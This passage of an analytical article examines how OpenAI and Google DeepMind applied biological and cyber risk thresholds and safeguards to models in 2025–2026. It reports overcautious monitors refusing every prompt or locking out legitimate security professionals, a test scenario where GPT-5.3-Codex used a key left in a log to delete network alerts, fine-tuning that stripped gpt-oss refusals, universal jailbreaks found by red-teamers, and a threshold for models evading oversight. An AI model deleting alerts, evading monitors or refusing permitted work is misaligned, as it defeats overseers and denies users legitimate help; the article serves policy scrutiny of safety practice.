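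The experts answered only questions matched to their specialities, so if anything the table overstates how well experts perform. On longer tasks, such as designing DNA fragments or automating a laboratory procedure, gpt-5-thinking scored sometimes slightly above o3 and sometimes slightly below it. On a new troubleshooting test that OpenAI built from unpublished protocols, gpt-5-thinking beat o3 by one percentage point, while o3 had the highest score for tacit knowledge.

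Yet OpenAI went on classifying o3 as below High. Test scores alone cannot account for the different treatment of the two models.

### The safeguards that came with the label

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and to give only general answers about research that could be used for good or harm. It also added two layers of monitoring that cover all of the product's traffic. A fast classifier sends conversations about biology to a second, reasoning model, which determines whether the user sees the response. Both check the user's messages, the agent's tool use and its final answer.

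The company also searches conversations for signs of misuse, bans offenders and may report extreme cases to the police. It set up a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks and a procedure for fixing weaknesses quickly. It was still building a trusted access program that would give researchers in biodefence and the life sciences detailed answers on dual-use topics while continuing to block weapons work. OpenAI listed general measures for protecting the model's weights, such as access controls and monitoring, but published no test of how well they work.

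These safeguards burdened users. OpenAI tuned the monitors to miss as little dangerous content as possible, which meant more false alarms. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content, but about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. In SecureBio's agent and long-form tests, gpt-5-thinking with safeguards refused every prompt.

The 84% figure is far from the near perfection Heidecke had asked for, although it measures a single layer on hard cases. OpenAI's defense relies on the attacker needing weeks or months of help, and so having to defeat several layers repeatedly without losing the account. That argument weakens if the attacker can find one jailbreak that works throughout or spread the work over many accounts, and OpenAI took steps against both.

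The outside testers found weaknesses, most of them before launch. Over four rounds of testing, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, discovered seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reports that it patched all seven. The research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the system and found three attacks that got past some, but not all, of the defences. It warned that the heavy reliance on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use could be a single point of failure, but considered the product more resistant than comparable models it had tested. These findings come from OpenAI's summary of the testers' work.

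OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, helped people with scientific training outside biology answer written quizzes on two biological agents. Participants averaged 50.5% on one quiz with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% with ordinary resources such as search engines. On the other quiz, they averaged 36.9% with ChatGPT agent and 37.8% without it. The trial was too small to detect anything but a large effect, and it shows little about the model without safeguards.

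In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran commended OpenAI on behalf of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, for acting without proof of the risk. But she also asked how well the system would resist jailbreaks and how fast OpenAI could detect a determined attacker. The prospect of such praise is one possible motive for the High designation.

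### New tools or ready safeguards

The new tools may be one reason OpenAI applied the label in July and not in April. SecureBio thought ChatGPT agent's ability to gather and combine sources would be particularly useful to a malicious user. Its virologists could also give the agent a long request covering background, experimental design and practical help, and have it complete everything in one session. According to *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025), OpenAI's Boaz Barak argues that an unprotected version could offer advice closer to an expert's. He thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

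This explanation is only partly right. The seven experts found ChatGPT agent weaker on tasks that used its tools than on plain questions, partly because of technical faults. More importantly, the explanation does not fit GPT-5. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking the same label even though SecureBio found it broadly similar to o3, and the company said it did so to prepare for later updates.

The safeguards were ready, which better fits both decisions. OpenAI had spent more than a year on them, had tried early versions on o3, and had announced in June that it expected to need them. By the time ChatGPT agent launched, the High label added little to what the company had already decided to spend. Keeping the safeguards for GPT-5 was then simpler than removing and restoring them for an update that might cross the threshold a few months later.

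Having safeguards ready doesn't make the decisions insincere. People who believed that their next model might help a terrorist would also build safeguards early and switch them on when they worked. OpenAI also hadn't finished every part of the system, since it was still patching attacks and designing trusted access. And if readiness were the whole explanation, OpenAI could have also applied the High label to o3, which already had early versions of the same protections. Labeling o3 High would have raised the question of whether the company had released a High model in April without the required safeguards.

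The decision about o3 may therefore be the most revealing. In April, rating o3 High would have obliged OpenAI to hold it back until its safeguards were good enough. In July, OpenAI could meet that condition. The evidence is consistent with the company rating a model High only once it could meet the safeguard requirement, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI avoided a trigger in April.

### Safeguards that cannot follow the weights

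OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Both are open-weight models, which users can download, run on their own machines and modify. The larger model performs nearly as well as OpenAI's o4-mini on general tests and can run on a single data-centre chip.

Most of the safeguards on ChatGPT agent would have been useless for open-weight models. OpenAI cannot monitor conversations on someone else's computer, ban the user or fix a jailbreak in a copy it doesn't control. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company can neither add protections after an open release nor revoke access. The other half of what High requires is securing the weights, which makes no sense when the developer gives them away.

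Only protections built into an open-weight model remain after someone downloads it, and these proved weak in gpt-oss. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, but its researchers reduced the refusal rate to nearly zero with a little further training. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. The larger gpt-oss model still performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in this way.

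A High finding would therefore have blocked the release unless OpenAI invented safeguards that survive modification of the model. OpenAI had a stronger reason to prefer a negative finding here than in any other decision it made that summer.

### The worst-case study

Earlier developers of open-weight models had mainly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. This test is easy to pass and gives little information about what a determined attacker could do. In a harder test, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as attackers and tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

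OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who has expert knowledge of machine learning, data on harmful tasks and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for answering unsafe prompts. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it a mixture of public, private and artificial data, including protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles that require breaking into software to find a hidden code.

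The training raised the biology scores considerably, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The modified model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge but scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It remained worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, despite training data aimed at that weakness. On SecureBio's external tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

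OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training. The company did not run the same experiment for AI self-improvement, where it considered the model far from the threshold.

The study's main comparison is with o3. OpenAI had already determined in April that o3 was below High, and the modified model was generally weaker than o3, so it should also be below High. The logic is sound, but any doubt about the April determination applies to this conclusion too. The conclusion also fits poorly with what OpenAI did two days later. In SecureBio's tests, both the modified gpt-oss and gpt-5-thinking performed much like o3, yet OpenAI treated only gpt-5-thinking as High.

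Wallace and colleagues also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what was already available. They compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and found that on most biology tests at least one scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. But gpt-oss was clearly better at troubleshooting laboratory work, and its modified version beat DeepSeek's model by about three to five points on SecureBio's tests. The researchers had not fine-tuned the other three models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier.

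This comparison could not show that gpt-oss was below High, because the framework measures uplift against the tools of 2021. OpenAI treated the comparison as a separate question and gave it more weight than in earlier releases. The researchers warned that relying on it alone was dangerous, because a series of open releases, none of them a clear advance on the last, could gradually push the frontier to High or Critical. OpenAI had used the same reasoning in July to justify treating ChatGPT agent as High.

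### The outside review and its limits

OpenAI invited outside experts to critique the study's methods rather than repeat the work, explaining that this kind of fine-tuning takes a lot of resources. The negative finding therefore had not been independently replicated before the release. Since then, the public weights have allowed anyone with enough money and skill to try to replicate it.

METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, plus one that OpenAI partly addressed. Several of the recommendations made the study more demanding. For example, METR asked OpenAI to train the model on material closer to ProtocolQA, because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests and ProtocolQA seemed especially important to whether a model would count as High. OpenAI did this, and the model still fell short.

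OpenAI only partly addressed one of METR's recommendations, the one most relevant to whether a developer is avoiding the trigger. METR wanted clear criteria for High, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it uses a holistic process. When METR asked again, the company said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but would not disclose them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Thresholds fixed in advance would be good evidence that OpenAI did not interpret the results to suit itself. But because outsiders cannot see the thresholds, they cannot check whether gpt-oss missed them narrowly or by a wide margin, or whether o3 and gpt-5-thinking fell on different sides of them.

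The terms of the review also limited what it could establish. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at the company's request. Recommendations had to be achievable within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The threat model also left out better-funded actors, and METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the result for others to use.

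Wallace and colleagues list weaknesses in their study. Their training dataset was fairly small, they used simple tools, and they did not try to restore the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. Any of these could have led them to underestimate the worst case. Most of the biology tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps in weapons work, and their results had margins of error of several points.

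### What the two decisions reveal about incentives

Within three weeks, OpenAI handled uncertainty about the High threshold in two different ways. It treated ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking as High because it could not be sure that they were below the threshold. For gpt-oss, it relied on a finding that the model had not reached the threshold. OpenAI took the more cautious approach when its safeguards were ready, but not when a High finding would have blocked the release. This is the pattern one would expect from a company that demands stronger evidence that a model has reached the threshold when a High designation would be more disruptive.

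An honest company could have produced the same pattern. The modified gpt-oss was weaker than o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests, while ChatGPT agent had at least some abilities that o3 lacked. OpenAI applied the label to gpt-5-thinking in anticipation of its own later updates to the model, but gpt-oss would receive no updates from OpenAI. Similar open-weight models were already available, so withholding gpt-oss would have protected the public less than withholding a model far more capable than its competitors.

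The argument about updates is the weakest part of that defence. Other people can improve an open-weight model with better tools or more training, and the developer cannot respond with better safeguards. Given the same degree of doubt, a developer should therefore be more cautious before an open release than before a hosted one, but OpenAI was less cautious.

The worst-case study makes it unlikely that OpenAI was simply avoiding the trigger. A company determined to avoid it would hardly have spent heavily on making its own model more dangerous, trained the model on its weakest subject and published the results. But OpenAI may still have judged the results leniently, since only it knew where the threshold was.

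A better test would be an open-weight model that performs as well as one OpenAI already treats as High. The later gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI describes as safety reasoning models, don't provide that test because OpenAI built them on gpt-oss, whose weights were already public. OpenAI has kept the High biological label for its hosted models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in 2026. It reports that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on a benchmark drawn from real laboratory protocols, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5.

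Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They suggested that releasing such models safely would then require new techniques, such as ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks, and a strengthening of society's defences against biological attack.

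## Google DeepMind's safeguards after an early warning

On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind published the safety results for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that tests several hypotheses at once before it answers. The model had reached an alert threshold, a test result set below a capability threshold to warn that a model may be close to it. Google added safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse and continued to study whether the model had crossed the capability threshold. It did not assign Deep Think a formal status, as Anthropic had when it put Opus 4 under ASL-3 and OpenAI had when it labeled ChatGPT agent High. By November, Google had decided that the model was below the capability threshold. It has since kept safeguards on models that it officially places below the threshold.

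### What Google found in Deep Think

Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels, or CCLs. The one at issue here is CBRN Uplift Level 1. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), a model reaches this level if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties, compared with someone who has no generative AI.

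The alert rested mainly on expert judgment. Eight specialists from inside the company and seven from outside used the model without its new safeguards to work through attack scenarios, acting as attackers with few resources. They estimated how much time the model would save an attacker and how much it would improve the chance of success. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without AI, but judged that the model helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process.

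The other evidence was less concerning. Deep Think beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test of biology and chemistry that Google reported. Its longer answers were often more detailed than those of earlier models, but they did not consistently get a user past the hardest steps. Outside testers found occasional errors that only an expert would notice, which limits how much a novice could rely on the model.

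Google could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL and concluded that it needed more evaluation to find out. It launched Deep Think with training and filters to block dangerous answers, limits on each person's use, and a system that reviews conversations afterwards. Software flags suspicious use, human reviewers check it, and Google can disable the account. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Google relied on the assumption that someone making a weapon would need many interactions with the model. It published no figures on how often the safeguards worked.

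In August 2025, Google left open whether the model had reached the CCL, but it did almost everything that a positive finding would have required. It wrote an internal safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before launch. The security of the model's weights already matched Security Level 2 on a scale devised by the research institute RAND, the level that Google's policy required at this CCL.

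The burden on users is hard to measure. Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests, and it scored 9.9% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of following instructions while remaining safe. That test covers Google's general content rules, so it doesn't show whether the weapons safeguards caused the lower score.

### A lower finding with the safeguards still on

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published in November 2025, states that, for Deep Think, "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". The report does not describe the analysis.

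Google had meanwhile rewritten the threshold. Under its September 2025 policy, a model reaches CBRN Uplift Level 1 if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" in set scenarios and this leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. The new wording makes the level easier to reach by covering better-equipped attackers. But it also makes the level harder to reach by requiring a judgment about real-world harm, whereas the old wording mainly concerned ability. Google did not specify which wording it had used to clear Deep Think.

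Under the new rules, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for CBRN. It did significantly better than earlier models on a set of laboratory questions, with a notable gain over Deep Think in planning DNA cloning, and showed no significant change on virology troubleshooting. Gemini 3 Pro was at least as capable on these tests as its predecessor, which had reached the alert threshold. This suggests that the revised method accounts for part of the difference.

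Google had other grounds for the lower finding. Experts who tried to extract dangerous help gained little except time. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but contained little that a web search would not find. Outside testers thought the model might save time for trained users, while people with less training got minimal help and were sometimes worse off. Google also considered preliminary results from a Frontier Model Forum laboratory trial with novices that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, but gave no figures.

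Google kept its CBRN safeguards active on Gemini 3 Pro anyway and called this precautionary. If it had changed the threshold to avoid the safeguards, it would presumably have switched them off. Keeping them took little extra work, though, because Google had already built them for Deep Think.

### The cyber alert

The cybersecurity warning came earlier and has lasted longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. That level was then defined as helping enough with high-impact attacks to reduce their cost to a tenth or less. Google responded with safeguards and more frequent testing. Deep Think reached the same threshold and solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in a test of skills such as reconnaissance, writing attack tools and avoiding detection.

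Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6, but with weaker tools and shorter runs. On two of the 11, Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut. Google's specialists scored strictly and counted both as successes because they thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

Google DeepMind declared that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL, based on preliminary results from a newer and harder test. Google had expected the old challenges to become too easy, so it commissioned 13 more that simulate complete attacks, in which the model must break in, map the network and break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish.

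That inference has a gap, because the level concerns uplift, and a human attacker can do the steps at which the model fails. Google itself treats partial automation of the key skills as a way to make attacks cheaper. A model that solves 11 of 12 professional-level tasks but cannot run a whole attack alone might still help a competent criminal a lot. Google can reasonably reply that its specialists also read the transcripts and had estimated the cost of each phase in more than ten major attacks. But it published neither those estimates nor the score at which a model would reach the level, and the September revision had removed the tenfold cost reduction from the definition, so outsiders have no number against which to check the finding.

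The cyber safeguards are narrow. Google tries to block concrete help with an attack, but Gemini 3 Pro may discuss known vulnerabilities, defensive programming and general attack techniques that anyone can look up. The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, and the safeguards stayed active, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents.

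### Tracked capability levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, introduced tracked capability levels (TCLs) on 17 April 2026. They cover models that could contribute to "significant" harm but not to the "severe" harm that defines a CCL. A TCL marks a capability that is dangerous in itself, whereas an alert threshold warns that a model may reach a CCL before the next full assessment.

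| Level | What reaching it means | What follows under version 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert threshold | A CCL may be close | Closer assessment and a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If Google judges the risk acceptable and the CCL distant, it may adjust the alert threshold instead |
| TCL | Risk of significant harm | Safeguards, and an internal decision before external release that the remaining risk is acceptable |
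| CCL | Risk of severe harm | The same, plus a safety case and a higher recommended level of security. Google also aims to inform governments if the CCL poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |

There are two TCLs. The CBRN one covers the same attackers and scenarios as the CCL above it and differs only in the scale of harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI in the newsletter frontierrisk, welcomes the new tier as a way to manage risks before they become severe. But the reviewer objects that Google never explains where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. The company could therefore place a worrying model on either side without contradicting its policy. Cybersecurity has no TCL, although it is the field where Gemini models have repeatedly reached the alert.

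The other TCL concerns a model's ability to understand its own situation and evade oversight well enough that it might undermine human control. Its wording is almost identical to Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, which was a CCL in 2025, so Google has moved a critical level down to a tier where it no longer has to make a safety case. The change may still have increased what Google must do in practice. In November 2025, the company described its work on this risk as exploratory and had set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk, whereas version 3.1 requires periodic risk assessments that also cover high-risk use inside the company.

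Version 3.1 also raised the security that Google recommends at the CCLs for misuse to Security Level 2+, which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The change increases protection once a model reaches one of these CCLs, but it also gives Google slightly more reason to find that a model has not reached one. The policy's flexibility limits this pressure. Google may accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, and it may count rivals' poorly protected models as a reason why its own release adds little risk.

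### From the July statement to Gemini 4 Argon

Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios in July 2026 that the company would not launch a model that reached a critical capability level (CCL) without appropriate mitigations (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*). She said that no model had reached that level. Under her commitment, reaching a CCL blocks a launch only if the safeguards aren't ready, and Google had been running safeguards since Deep Think partly so that they would be ready.

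The company announced a biosecurity program the same day and gave more trusted researchers and governments access to its models. It classes such access as a "low-risk" restricted release. For these releases, version 3.1 lets Google skip the assessment against its thresholds if the responsible internal body would accept the remaining risk even if the model had reached a threshold. Google can therefore find that a model has reached a threshold after the first outside users already have it.

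Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported on 1 October 2026 that Google was withholding its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and giving it only to vetted cybersecurity experts. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*, these experts and Google's own teams would get the model without its cyber guardrails, while the company strengthened its safeguards against misuse and other risks.

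The safety documents followed in October. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately against the CBRN CCL and the new CBRN TCL, and tests how well the safeguards cover harmful requests and withstand jailbreaks. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October.

Mowshowitz, who reviewed the documents in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that the summary of frontier risks "cannot rule out various thresholds". This is more cautious than Google's position on Gemini 3 Pro, for which it declared that no CCL had been reached. The phrase could refer to TCLs as well as CCLs, so it is unclear how much more cautious the new position is. Mowshowitz also complains that he often could not tell what the reported scores meant.

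### Acting early and deferring the finding

On a charitable view, this system lets Google act early without penalty. A formal finding can delay a launch, but after an alert Google can turn on its filters, keep testing and later conclude that the model was safe, without having to retract a finding. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes safeguards below the CCLs as part of the company's standard development, and Google's conduct with Gemini 3 Pro supports this description.

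The same arrangement could also let Google look careful indefinitely without ever declaring that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), which would bring heavier duties. This concern is weak for Deep Think, because Google had already written the safety case and met the security standard. It is stronger for Gemini 3 Pro in cybersecurity. Google's report on that model describes safeguards but no safety case, so declaring the CCL reached would have required substantial work before launch, and Google had wide discretion in interpreting the results.

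A firm rule about doubtful cases would limit that discretion. The Gemini 3 Pro report contains such a rule. If Google DeepMind cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it designates the model as having reached it and "mitigate[s] accordingly". Version 3.1 of the framework has no such general rule, and its duties apply when an assessment "indicates" that a model has reached a level. As with OpenAI's High label, the company acts more cautiously than it has promised to.

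The public has probably lost little protection from the missing findings so far, since the safeguards were running anyway. The missing safety case matters more as models improve. Filters that suffice for a model near the threshold may not suffice for one well past it, and Google would have to use the safety case to argue that its filters are still sufficient. King's promise not to launch also depends on Google's own finding, and the GovAI reviewer notes that the framework does not specify who can block a deployment. Google could reduce the doubt about cybersecurity by announcing, before it tests its next model, how many of the 13 simulated attacks a model must complete to reach the critical level.

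## OpenAI's High cyber designation for GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although, as with ChatGPT agent, the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. The new safeguards affected software developers, the product's main customers, whereas the biological safeguards of 2025 had mostly affected people who asked about pathogens. Within days, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking a California law by applying only some of the safeguards its framework lists for High models.

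### The approach to High

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter to real attackers. OpenAI's main worry is that a High model would let attackers do much more of what they already do.

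On capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a program to find a hidden code, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In December, OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High cyber capability.

The next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, came out on 18 December without the High designation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) explains that the company had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI's leadership and its Safety Advisory Group judged that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the necessary consistency, but they expected other models to reach High soon.

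OpenAI was already testing safeguards for such a model. That December, red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, began testing a new monitor for dangerous cyber requests. They ran it on GPT-5.2 and later on GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had just placed below High.

### What changed in seven weeks

OpenAI uses one benchmark for each of the three skills. Professional-level capture-the-flag challenges test a model's skill with exploits. Cyber Range tests whether it can carry out whole attacks in a simulated network. CVE-Bench tests consistency by having a model find and exploit real flaws in web applications without a description of them. For each benchmark, OpenAI set a "canary threshold", a score that indicates a model may have High capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives this as the reason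 the company could not rule out High capability.

Irregular, a security company that tests frontier models, ran its own challenges for OpenAI.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capture-the-flag, professional | – | Level with GPT-5.3-Codex | Level with GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench | – | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range scenarios solved | 7 of 11 attempted | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
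| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

The gain of three percentage points on CVE-Bench is tiny. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so it amounts to about three more successes in 102 attempts. Yet CVE-Bench is the test of consistency, and a lack of consistency had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High. The system card doesn't give the passing scores, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.2-Codex narrowly missed the one for CVE-Bench or whether OpenAI based its December judgment on something else.

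The Cyber Range score rose much more, from 53% to 80%. But OpenAI counts a scenario as solved if the model succeeds once in 16 tries, so the score is a weak measure of reliability. Half of the four-scenario gain over GPT-5.2-Codex came from scenarios that OpenAI had just added. GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten of the 11 older scenarios, one more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had released in November without the High designation.

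How the model solved some scenarios is more worrying than the totals. In one, it had to notice that a server was running an altered program, find a copy, work out how the program functioned and use a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. In another, GPT-5.3-Codex set off the network's alarms, then found a key that OpenAI had mistakenly left in a log file and used it to delete the alerts. After OpenAI removed the key, the model could not solve the scenario, so OpenAI recorded it as a failure.

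Outside testers disagreed about how much had changed. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the model as "materially similar" to its two predecessors. The model completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, often because it lost track of the task between stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. Irregular ran the older models with different software, so its comparison is rough. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, however, saw the model make new discoveries after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks.

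OpenAI could have argued that GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach High. It regards passing all three benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient for that designation, partly because its simulated networks have no defenders trying to stop the attack. But its framework provides for clearing a model when its automated test results stay below set warning levels, and GPT-5.3-Codex had exceeded them. Clearing it without deeper research would have meant disregarding the company's own warning levels.

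Further research into whether GPT-5.3-Codex met the High threshold would probably have delayed its launch. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, so a delay would have left OpenAI's customers comparing the new Claude with an older Codex. The High label let OpenAI release the model without settling the question. This fits the explanation that taking precautions can be less burdensome than finding out whether they are needed, although OpenAI has not said that it chose the label for this reason.

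OpenAI's public statements about the designation did not match. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to hit High for cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI said only that it was treating the model as High. Altman's version is simpler and makes the model sound more impressive, but it presents a precaution as a finding that the model had reached High.

### What developers lost

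GPT-5.3-Codex came with monitors that read prompts, answers and the model's use of tools. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* developer page, the company sent suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, which it considered less capable in cybersecurity. At first it applied these checks to whole accounts, so a developer whose security work looked suspicious could also lose access to the new model for ordinary programming. To regain access, individuals had to verify their identity through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber, and companies could apply for their whole team. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

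Logged-in users could do advanced security work by default, but people who frequently did such work had to verify their identity to continue. They included people who test companies' defences for a living or take malicious software apart to study it. OpenAI continued to monitor verified users and could withdraw access from those who repeatedly asked for help with harmful actions.

OpenAI was slow to tell users about the switch. When it published the page, only a test version of its command-line tool notified them. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, a paying customer reported noticing on 12 February that the model had become slower, then finding GPT-5.2 named in the logs. The customer later complained that it had happened again, even though they had verified their identity. On OpenAI's own forum, in a thread titled *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user accused the company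 of locking people out with false alarms. These isolated complaints can't show how common the problem was.

OpenAI did not publish the number of affected users. It expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic". That estimate may be accurate but still understate the burden on security professionals, because they account for only a small part of traffic.

The monitor's test results suggest that false alarms were a problem. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, it caught 78% of the prompts it was supposed to catch, but only 37% of the prompts it flagged belonged in that group. For the model's answers, the figures were 89% and 24%. By comparison, about 65% of what OpenAI's biology monitor flagged in its own hard test was dangerous. The two tests used different examples, so the gap is only suggestive, but there is good reason to expect one because a request to find a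 flaw in a server looks much the same whether the person asking owns the server or wants to steal from it.

GPT-5.2, the fallback model, was also an odd choice if the aim was to withhold dangerous skills. It did better than GPT-5.3-Codex in Irregular's tests on simulated network attacks and on finding flaws, though it did worse in OpenAI's Cyber Range. Rerouting therefore probably hindered an attacker's sustained, multi-step work more than it hindered separate tasks. That is consistent with OpenAI's view that the severe danger comes from long campaigns.

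Developers who wanted to build GPT-5.3-Codex into their own products had to wait. Zvi Mowshowitz confirmed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that the model was at first available only in OpenAI's Codex products and not through the API, which lets other companies' software call a model. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that OpenAI also offered $10 million in API credits for defensive cybersecurity work. The High designation explains only part of the delay, since OpenAI had also released GPT-5.2-Codex first to paying ChatGPT users and planned to widen access later. When OpenAI opened its most cyber-capable models to the API, it kept the power to suspend an entire customer organisation over suspicious traffic if the organisation did not give each user a separate identifier.

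These restrictions suggest that developers sometimes activate safeguards even when users will notice. They also left sizeable gaps. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the monitor and found six that worked on every test prompt. In another 2,151 hours, they found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to build a single-message attack that succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests when given up to 200 tries. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks from its own campaign did not justify delaying the launch, because attackers would still face other defences, such as account bans.

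### The alleged breach of SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Such a model might deceive its overseers or sabotage safety research.

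The dispute is about two neighbouring cells of a table in OpenAI's framework. The cell listing safeguards for High cybersecurity requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, meaning heavy use inside OpenAI, with no further condition. In the cell describing the risks, OpenAI warns that "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to bypass its technical controls could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

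OpenAI reads the condition in the risk cell as applying to the safeguard too. In the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had always meant to require the safeguards only for a High model that can also operate independently for long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do so. A spokesperson told Nolan that proxy tests and expert judgment, including the Safety Advisory Group's, supported this conclusion, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

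Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article setting out the Midas Project's case, that Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler agreed. The Midas Project also argued that if the text was unclear, OpenAI should have corrected it before the release.

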